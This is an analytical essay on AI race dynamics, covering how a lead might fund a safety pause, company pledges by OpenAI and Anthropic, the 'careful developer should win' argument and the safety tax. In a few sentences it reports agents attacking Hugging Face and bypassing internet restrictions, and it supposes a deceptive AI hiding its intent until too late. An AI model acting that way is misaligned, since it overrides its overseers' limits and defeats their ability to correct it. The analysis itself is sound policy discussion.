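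| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both usually make a disaster more likely here. But if, for example, teams know only their own capabilities and have almost no enmity, an extra team can slightly reduce the danger, because the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and can therefore be more cautious.

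More surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know where they stand in the race. Teams become more careful when they discover they are far ahead, but they cut precautions when they find the contest is close, and on average the second effect is larger. Today's AI companies can test each other's models as soon as they are released, so their situation is closer to the last column than to the first.

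Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries can keep an agreement more easily if each can see what the other is doing. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two concern different kinds of knowledge. A developer may hurry if it learns how capable its rival is, but may feel able to take care if it can check that its rival is doing so. Inspectors would therefore be especially useful if they could report on precautions without revealing capabilities, though this might be hard.

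The model explains well why a developer with a small lead would cut corners. It is weaker evidence that a developer with a large lead would not. In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. A real company makes more money if it stays well ahead, and Anthropic wants to "lock in" the American lead rather than use it up.

### Longer races and better safety research

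In the original model, each team chooses its precautions once. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues simulated developers who compete over many rounds and copy whichever strategies do well. When supremacy was near, developers who ignored safety tended to win, but this was bad for society only under some conditions. When the race was long, society sometimes did better if developers took risks, because the benefits came earlier. Whether haste is a problem therefore depends on how dangerous and how near the technology is.

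Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe analyse races between states that have to trade safety against performance in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In such races, a competitor may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Suppose safety research cuts the risk at any given pace by a third. If a state responds by doubling its pace, and the risk rises in proportion, its risk ends up a third higher than before. A leader that stopped for six months and then used what it had learned to go twice as fast could lose the safety benefit of the pause in the same way.

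### Keeping AI within the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described what a pause has to achieve in essays published in 2025, including *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety*. He compares the capability frontier, the most capable AI anyone has built, with the safety range, the levels of capability that developers could handle safely. People are safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Developers can extend the range through safety research, find out how close the frontier is to the edge of the range, and hold the frontier back when necessary.

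A lead mainly gives the leading developer time to pause. If safety research makes no progress during the pause, the range of systems that can be built safely will be no larger when it ends. If nobody can measure the danger, the developer won't know when to start the pause.

Suppose the frontier is at 60 and advances by 4 points a month, while the safety range extends to 80 and grows by 2 points a month. After ten months both are at 100, and the frontier is about to leave the range. If the leader stops there for six months, the range grows to 112. The leader can then advance for another six months before the frontier reaches the limit of the range again. A six-month lead therefore postpones the danger by a year. To avoid it altogether, the leader would have to double the speed of safety research within that year or halve its own pace afterwards.

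Carlsmith hopes that AI will speed up safety research. In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), he describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can do a great deal of useful safety work but cannot yet overpower people. This would be the best time to use a lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives similar reasons for slowing down late in an intelligence explosion: AI systems would be much better research assistants by then, and going too fast would be more dangerous.

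But a fast pace shortens the time researchers have with each AI assistant. If each generation of models is the best available for six months, doubling the pace cuts that to three. Researchers can then do only half as much safety work with each generation, unless that work also becomes twice as fast. AI might write the code for their experiments in half the time, but it would be harder to speed up the people who have to decide whether to trust the results, especially if they suspect the AI is trying to mislead them.

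This has already become a practical problem. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post highly critical of Anthropic, describes what the testing organisation METR found during eleven weeks inside the company in the autumn of 2026. Capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. If that is right, Anthropic would have to slow down considerably just to give its safety researchers as much time with each level of capability as they used to have.

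### The nearest rival

Suppose the leading American company is 26 weeks ahead of the best Chinese company but only seven weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it pauses for more than seven weeks, the American competitor overtakes it, and the safety of the most advanced AI then depends on that competitor's precautions. The company can therefore use only seven weeks of the country's 26-week lead.

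If the two companies agree to pause together, they can wait until a third company catches up. They can use the full 26 weeks only if every other company ahead of China joins them. In general, a pause can last as long as the lead over the nearest developer outside the agreement.

If tighter export controls doubled America's lead over China to 52 weeks, the leading company, acting alone, could still pause for only seven weeks before its closest American rival caught up. The policies that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic recommend against China would therefore give that company no extra time.

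The figures in this example are fairly close to the real ones. American companies have recently held the top position for a median of about seven weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says these companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Companies cannot easily make an agreement among themselves, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. A government could instead order all its companies to slow down. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests several ways to do this:

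- Companies could spend all their computing power on serving customers for a time, which would stop them from training better models.
- They could spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, so nobody would gain much by disguising other work as safety.
- They could use AI in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

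If American companies paused together, China might need longer to catch up than the length of the current American lead. AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy. If the lead is six months, the estimate implies that China would advance at half its present speed without those advances. mtslive, in *America First*, likewise speculates that American companies could coordinate to slow frontier development while keeping their lead.

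Theft could make the pause much shorter. If a rival steals the leader's best model just before a pause, the rival can keep working on it while the leader waits. The rival would have fewer chips but would no longer be six months behind. Even if nobody steals the model, the leader may be afraid to pause because somebody might.

But this does little to support the case for speed, because a country that hurries with poor security also speeds up its rival. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Improving security is therefore one of the best uses of the first few months of a pause.

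### Whether a year would be enough

AI Futures Project gives figures to illustrate what a pause might achieve. At full speed, AI would go from being able to do all programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that it irreversibly takes control from humans. Careful regulation could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group emphasises that it is very uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

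If these figures are roughly right, using the lead for safety would be well worthwhile. Bostrom's figures implied that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. Permanent loss of control may not mean extinction, but a 35-point reduction in its risk is large enough to justify the delay anyway. Yet a 40% risk would remain after the United States had used up its lead. An international agreement might provide years or even decades, so on these figures a lead is a poor substitute for one.

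If safety measures slow a country down very little, it hardly needs a lead to adopt them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates want would affect America's position against China by perhaps 1% or 2%. The essay starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power, so a loss of that size would barely matter.

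A large lead is most useful if alignment is moderately hard, so that a few extra months or a year would make a big difference. Nobody knows whether it is that hard. The safety argument for racing therefore relies on a fairly specific guess about the difficulty of alignment, as well as on the leader's willingness to stop.

### What companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

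Anthropic, one of the most safety-conscious companies, said that close competition makes it less willing to stop, which is good evidence that competition has this effect on developers. But the statement is poor evidence that a company with a lead would stop, because Anthropic didn't have to show what it would do with a lead and could decide for itself which leads were significant.

OpenAI did stop, at least partly. In August, after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved the October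 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

OpenAI had no comfortable lead when it did this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was beating OpenAI. A developer in a close race can therefore slow down, which counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead leaves no margin. But OpenAI acted only after something had gone visibly wrong. A more capable, deceptive AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it, in which case no incident would prompt a pause.

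The clearest case of a leader using up its lead is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay gave people time to fix the software weaknesses the model could find. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so Anthropic may have given up sales and publicity without slowing its research. Such a delay helps against criminals who would misuse the model, but not against the danger that AI research advances faster than anyone's ability to control it.

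### Amodei's proposals to slow down

In September Amodei proposed slowing the research itself. He wants independent evaluators to work inside each company first. Next would come coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then, as far as possible, coordination with governments such as China's. Bauschard explains that under this plan democracies could slow down only as much as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows.

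Amodei hopes to gain more time for safety work. Kumari reports his view that stricter chip controls and better protection against theft could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Yet he fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right about both, the first great danger will come well before the wider lead, and companies will have to deal with it in the time they already have.

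In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

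Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun training and running its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

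Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and he is right by the standards of the example above. Six weeks is most of a seven-week lead over domestic competitors, though less than a quarter of a 26-week lead over China. Anthropic may lose less than six weeks overall, because it continued its smaller research projects and expects them to make up some of the lost time. Meanwhile, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding ability. Google must have been working on these models before Anthropic's delay, but the releases show how quickly a domestic competitor can erase a lead.

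Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it can use the model for safety and security work, but not for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days, and to let the responsible agency extend the wait.

A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of AI. If each model helps to build its successor, a 14-day wait still allows up to 26 generations a year, while waits of 60 and 90 days allow about six and four. The nine-month wait that AI Futures Project proposes would allow little more than one. Such rules barely affect a company if AI research is slow anyway, but restrain it strongly in an intelligence explosion, when Aschenbrenner thought a pause would be most valuable.

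### Who decides when to stop

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that it slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that the company is the only source for the original and new dates, and that it alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The blog still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic also told investors about the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would be legally risky. Evaluators inside the company could check such claims in future, but the November essay doesn't say that anyone will check the 14-day wait.

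The company also has to recognise when it should stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out or why it would then stop. This is a serious problem for any plan to use a lead at the critical moment, because the evidence may be ambiguous and the people weighing it have money and years of work at stake. A clear signal may also come too late. According to AI Futures Project, by the time everyone agreed that AI could do all programming, developers might already have passed more dangerous milestones.

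A country that uses six months of its lead to slow down over moderately risky models won't have those months for very risky ones. But an early slowdown may shrink the lead much less than it seems to if the rival learns mainly by copying, or if the leader uses the time to improve its security.

Karpf objects to letting companies set the pace, and thinks an industry in an outright race for customers and investors should not police itself. Amodei largely agrees, which is why he asks for laws. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, worries about the regulators instead. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei explains at length how to align AI, but not how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

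Other critics think that slowing down would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defends President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. This objection would be decisive if a country slowed by more than its lead. Amodei rules that out, but doing so requires knowing how long the lead is. If it could be anywhere from four to eight months, a cautious government would plan to slow down by no more than four.

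AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close. That option makes a slowdown safer, but a new model takes months to train, so a government that waited until it saw a Chinese model catch up might act too late.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, but Trump rejected it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman responded by suggesting that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asked other companies to make the same commitment, but it set no threshold or timetable.

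The companies' support matters less than it might seem, because none of them can use the whole American lead alone without falling behind its American rivals. Unless the government orders them all to slow down or makes it legal for them to agree to do so, each can wait only until the next American company catches up.

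## The argument that careful developers should get there first

A company that cannot rely on its rivals to pause may decide that the safest thing it can do is stay ahead of them. Several founders of today's leading AI companies reasoned in this way. They thought AI might be extremely dangerous, and they built it anyway because they expected other people to build it with less care. The argument runs:

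1. Somebody will build transformative AI, whatever any one developer does.
2. Some developers are more careful than others.
3. Whoever builds it first will largely determine how things turn out.
4. Careful developers should therefore try to build it first.

Anyone who acts on this argument also assumes that they are one of the careful developers and that their joining the race will not make it much more dangerous.

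### Building friendly AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but around the turn of the century he was in a hurry to build it. His original reason was the danger of nanotechnology, not careless AI developers. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early forecast in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, but thought 2020 was a realistic date for self-improving AI. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which intended to build such an AI, probably within eight to ten years.

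*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to design an AI with benevolent motives. Its list of policies marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought this neglect of politics was a fundamental error, and his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky had also hoped that the most advanced projects would have the researchers best able to make AI friendly, but researchers can be very good at building AI without being careful about it.

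Yudkowsky (2008) gave a more practical reason for relying on a single team: it is much easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to change the politics of the whole world. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) added that AI's benefits would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They also warned that the developer most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win an arms race, which would undercut the hope that a careful team will win.

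Shane Legg had already made much the same objection before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a comment on one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, he argued that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that refused to build anything until it had solved safety would probably lose. Another commenter replied that there was no point in getting there faster without a plan that led somewhere good. Both were right, which is a serious problem for the argument that careful developers should get there first.

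In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai claims that MIRI's plan predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Legg had heard Yudkowsky speak about AGI in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced him to Peter Thiel, who invested in DeepMind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that trying to build AI and warning people about it are separate activities. He doubts that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, since they probably expected it to fail and chose a very different technical approach. But he accepts that the warnings may have brought powerful AI closer by making more people take it seriously. The evidence fits Byrnes's account better, since the links Dai describes involve ideas and introductions rather than competition.

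### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that became public largely because Musk sued Altman. A month later Altman proposed a project to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In another email, which OpenAI itself has published, he said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity.

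Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said Musk was worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". By 2017, Brockman and Sutskever were worried that Musk could become a dictator himself if he got the control he wanted over OpenAI.

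In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also feared a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It would typically do this once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

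OpenAI's promise to step aside follows from the argument. Someone who only wants a careful developer to win should not mind losing to another careful developer. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more precautions when they mind losing less, so a believable promise to step aside could make a close race safer. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to winning, and it never announced that any rival met both conditions.

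Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*. He wrote only that OpenAI expected it would sometimes work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside, and quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". If he is right, a developer would find it hardest to give up its lead when AGI was close, which is when OpenAI had promised to do so.

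### Anthropic's reasons

A group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company later described its strategy as a "calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes the passage with some scorn.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts more weight on research. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their answers. Anthropic also thought a company needed to know how to put new safety research into products quickly, which an outside research group would not learn.

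Anthropic admitted that it might accelerate the technology it was worried about. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only once the best public models had nearly caught up. It also generally kept private its research on making models more capable. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter found the reasoning cogent but wanted to know how likely Anthropic was to speed up the race and how bad that would be.

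### Three ways to help by being at the frontier

Developers who use the argument may have quite different plans for making AI safer.

| Plan | What the careful developer does | Position it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Win and restrain others | Uses its lead to stop or control less careful projects | First, and far enough ahead to act |
| Influence the industry | Gets competitors to copy its safety practices | Near enough to the front for competitors to care |
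| Do frontier safety research | Studies highly capable models and publishes the results | Access to models close to the frontier |

Only a developer that plans to win and restrain others has to be first. Researchers can learn a great deal from a model a few months behind the best one, and they may not have to work for the company that built it. Outside evaluators, for example, now study models inside Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that somebody has to build the models and let the researchers in. This is a good reason for one careful company to be near the frontier, but not for it to lead.

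In September 2026, Amodei described influence as Anthropic's goal. He called it a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and would make safety something companies compete on, which he calls a race to the top.

In November Amodei denied that this strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and described how it works. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

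He admits a "real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that a company can have some influence without leading. His rejection of racing to build safe AI first applies mainly to companies. In the same essay he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he still accepts the argument for winning when the race is between countries.

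Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a second race, to better safety practices, and that it draws competitors into both. This might be worthwhile if the practices were good enough, but he thinks even the best ones, including Anthropic's, are still "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei agrees that a company in second place can also influence others, Mowshowitz sees even less reason to accept the danger of leading.

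Mowshowitz also likes the recruiting story but thinks it could mislead companies. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about its safety practices, and other companies may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

Competitors sometimes copy Anthropic. In September 2026 it promised outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI soon promised the same. This is good evidence that one company can influence another. But companies can compete to look careful without becoming equally careful. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

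### When entering the race reduces risk

Suppose that a careful company is deciding whether to enter the race. If it stays out, somebody else will build transformative AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it enters, it will have a 25% chance of winning, and the risk will be only 10% if it wins. Ignoring any effect on the other developers, the overall risk after it enters is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

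The company's entry reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points, so it helps only if the added competition raises the risk by less than that. In general, the reduction equals the increase in the careful developer's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between its risk and everyone else's.

Competition could raise the risk by making AI arrive sooner, which would leave less time for safety work. In the last column of the table, each year of safety work is assumed to remove a quarter of the remaining risk, whoever wins.

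| Increase in the careful developer's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if another developer wins | Reduction in risk from entering | How much sooner AI must arrive to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 10% | 20% | 5 points | 12 months |
| 25 points | 2% | 20% | 4.5 points | 11 months |
| 25 points | 10% | 20% | 2.5 points | 5 to 6 months |
| 25 points | 15% | 20% | 1.25 points | 3 months |
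| 10 points | 10% | 20% | 1 point | 2 months |
| 5 points | 10% | 20% | 0.5 points | 1 month |

So a company that was twice as safe as its rivals, and had a one-in-four chance of beating them, would do more harm than good if it brought AI forward by six months. A company with a small chance of winning could cancel out the good it does by bringing AI forward by a few weeks.

The benefit also depends on whose chances of being first the company reduces. Taking its 25 points from a developer whose risk would have been 30% lowers the overall risk by 5 percentage points, but taking them from another fairly careful developer, whose risk would have been 12%, lowers it by only half a point. People who leave one company to start a safer one may compete mainly with their former employer for staff and customers. Their departure may also make that employer less careful. In the original example, if it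 raises the risk at the remaining developers from 20% to 23%, the overall risk rises by 2.25 points, which cancels nearly all of the benefit.

Influence can change the result in the other direction. If the company's example reduces everyone else's risk from 20% to 18%, the overall risk falls to 16%, a reduction of 4 percentage points instead of 2.5. A company with the same influence but no chance of winning would still reduce the risk by 2 points. If Amodei is right about how strong these effects are, influence could reduce risk almost as much as a one-in-four chance of winning.

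### How hard safety is

The difference in risk between careful and careless developers depends largely on how hard it is to make AI safe. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but people can prevent it with enough work. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

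A careful winner makes the most difference in the intermediate scenarios. If safety is easy, a careless company will probably manage it too, and if it is impossible, a careful company will fail unless it stops. If the three kinds of scenario are equally likely, the 10-point difference in the example could therefore be the average of a 30-point difference in the intermediate ones and no difference in the others.

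Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenarios is to collect evidence of the danger and warn everyone, which it could do without winning the race. It has also said that signs of such a scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, so it should act as though it might be in one until it has good evidence otherwise. That caution is hard to reconcile with advancing the frontier, unless the company learns enough from each new model to justify the danger.

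### Whether someone else would do it

Somebody would very likely build transformative AI eventually even if any one company gave up, but they might not build it as soon. A developer that brings AI forward by a year has changed something important even if AI was inevitable.

AI companies also have trouble claiming to be replaceable. Anthropic said in its 2023 statement that in 2019 several of its founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much models improve with more computing power and data. The same team had led the training of GPT-3. Other researchers would surely have discovered these laws eventually, but a company that hires exceptional people cannot easily claim that the field would have moved just as fast without them.

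A contract dispute in early 2026 shows replaceability more clearly. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the Pentagon cut its use of Claude after disagreeing with Anthropic over military uses and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI, which supports the claim that somebody else will step in. But the case also counts against the hope that careful developers can influence others from the frontier, because Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and still could not make the Pentagon accept its conditions.

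Five companies might each keep developing AI because they expect the other four to. Each could be right that stopping alone would achieve little, even though all five could slow AI down a great deal by stopping together. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, his main objection to a pause is that he wants the benefits of AI and thinks people can build it safely, and the behaviour of other developers is secondary.

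One commenter on Dai's post makes a more limited version of the argument. He thinks nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody will anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided you have a way to align it. No company claims to have a reliable way of aligning superintelligence, so by this argument none of them should be trying to win yet.

### Judging one's own care

Musk told OpenAI's first employees in 2015 that they had "right on our side". He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI, which was itself a response to DeepMind. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, though several could be more careful than the average developer.

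A company can easily be wrong about being safer than its rivals, and allowing for that doubt greatly reduces the expected benefit of entering the race. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 10 points safer than its rivals and a 40% chance that it is 10 points more dangerous. On average, it is only 2 points safer. If it has a 25% chance of winning, entering reduces the expected risk by half a point, compared with 2.5 points if it were certain to be 10 points safer. The companies that most overestimate their own care are also likely to be among those that enter, because people who doubt they could do it safely are more likely to stay out.

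Some differences between developers are measurable, such as how often their models obey malicious requests, but it is much harder to tell whether a company could control a system smarter than its staff.

Dai's criticism of MIRI applies here too. He argued that a small team working in secret could not find every hidden problem in time, so it could never be confident enough to launch a superintelligence. He concluded that a careful enough team would never use the AI it built, and that only a reckless team would. He compared this with cryptography, where some systems with published security proofs turned out to be insecure years later, even though experts had every reason to look for mistakes. Today's companies have far more staff than MIRI had, and they publish some of their safety research. But they also keep a lot secret, and outsiders have less time to find mistakes.

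Outside evaluators could help, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs that pay about $400,000, and he thinks an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Bank supervisors also work inside the institutions they watch, but the government requires banks to let them in.

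### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra time, extra money or lost capability that results from building an AI system safely. Suppose a careful developer could build transformative AI in 24 months without precautions, and its nearest rival needs 27 months. If precautions add 10% to the careful developer's time, it takes 26.4 months and still finishes first. If they add 15%, it takes 27.6 months and the rival finishes first. The careful developer stays ahead only if precautions add less than 12.5%.

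Sutskever mentioned the same difficulty in a January 2016 email. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and takeoff is fast, sharing OpenAI's research could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AGI came closer.

So far, some safety work has improved models enough to justify the resources it used. When OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, the extra training took less than 2% as much computing power as the original training. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. In 2023, Anthropic described many of its alignment methods as useful and economically valuable.

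But when safety takes this little time and money, the careful developer hardly needs to win, because competitors have their own reasons to adopt the same methods. When it takes a great deal of both, the careful developer is unlikely to win. The argument is strongest in between, where precautions take enough time and money to put off careless companies but not enough to make the careful developer lose the race.

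The tax may also rise. Customers like a polite chatbot, but they gain little from a long delay while researchers check whether a model is deceptive. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 is a more worrying example than the training of GPT-3, because the delay was almost as long as a typical lead over American competitors.

### Commercial pressure

A company that starts out careful may not stay that way. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk gave OpenAI under $45 million while it was a non-profit, and that its other donors together gave over $90 million. Musk told OpenAI it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Few donors could provide that much, but investors could, and they expected a return.

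In 2023 OpenAI cited two safeguards, its promise to help other projects and a cap on its investors' profits, as reasons to trust its incentives. By the spring of 2026 it had given up both. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in its yearly tax filings and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the removal of the word "safely" with the company's restructuring as a for-profit business.

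Changes in wording are weak evidence of how a company will act, and OpenAI paused some of its training later in 2026. The lost promises matter more, because OpenAI had made them for situations where money and safety would conflict. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, partly because of its competitors. So both companies that set out to be the careful alternative have weakened promises that might have restrained them.

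Amodei acknowledges that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincerely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first, because Amodei is not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. In the example, if commercial pressure raised the careful company's risk from 10% to 15%, the benefit of its entry would be halved.

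### Whether new companies sped up the field

The clearest early effect of OpenAI's entry was on salaries. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. Musk later urged Brockman to pay whatever it took, because otherwise DeepMind would "whip" OpenAI. Such bidding partly moves researchers between companies, but high pay also draws new people into the field.

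OpenAI had a much larger effect when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks and announced a competing chatbot in February 2023. That month, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Google had already invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and built chatbots that it had not released. So OpenAI clearly made Google release its products sooner, but it is harder to tell how much it sped up the next generation of models.

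Anthropic's record is mixed. It may have delayed the race by a few months by withholding Claude in 2022. Critics say its leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would not push the frontier forward, but Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 in early 2024. OpenAI and Google would have kept improving their models without Anthropic, though probably with less urgency.

Nobody has measured how many months sooner transformative AI will arrive because of these companies. They fairly clearly intensified competition, and Amodei accepts that leading companies accelerate the field. With the numbers in the example, speeding up the field by six months would be enough to outweigh the good that a careful entrant did.

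### What the winner does next

The break-even calculation assumes that the danger ends once somebody has won. But suppose a careful company builds transformative AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and two months later a careless one builds the same thing with a 20% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

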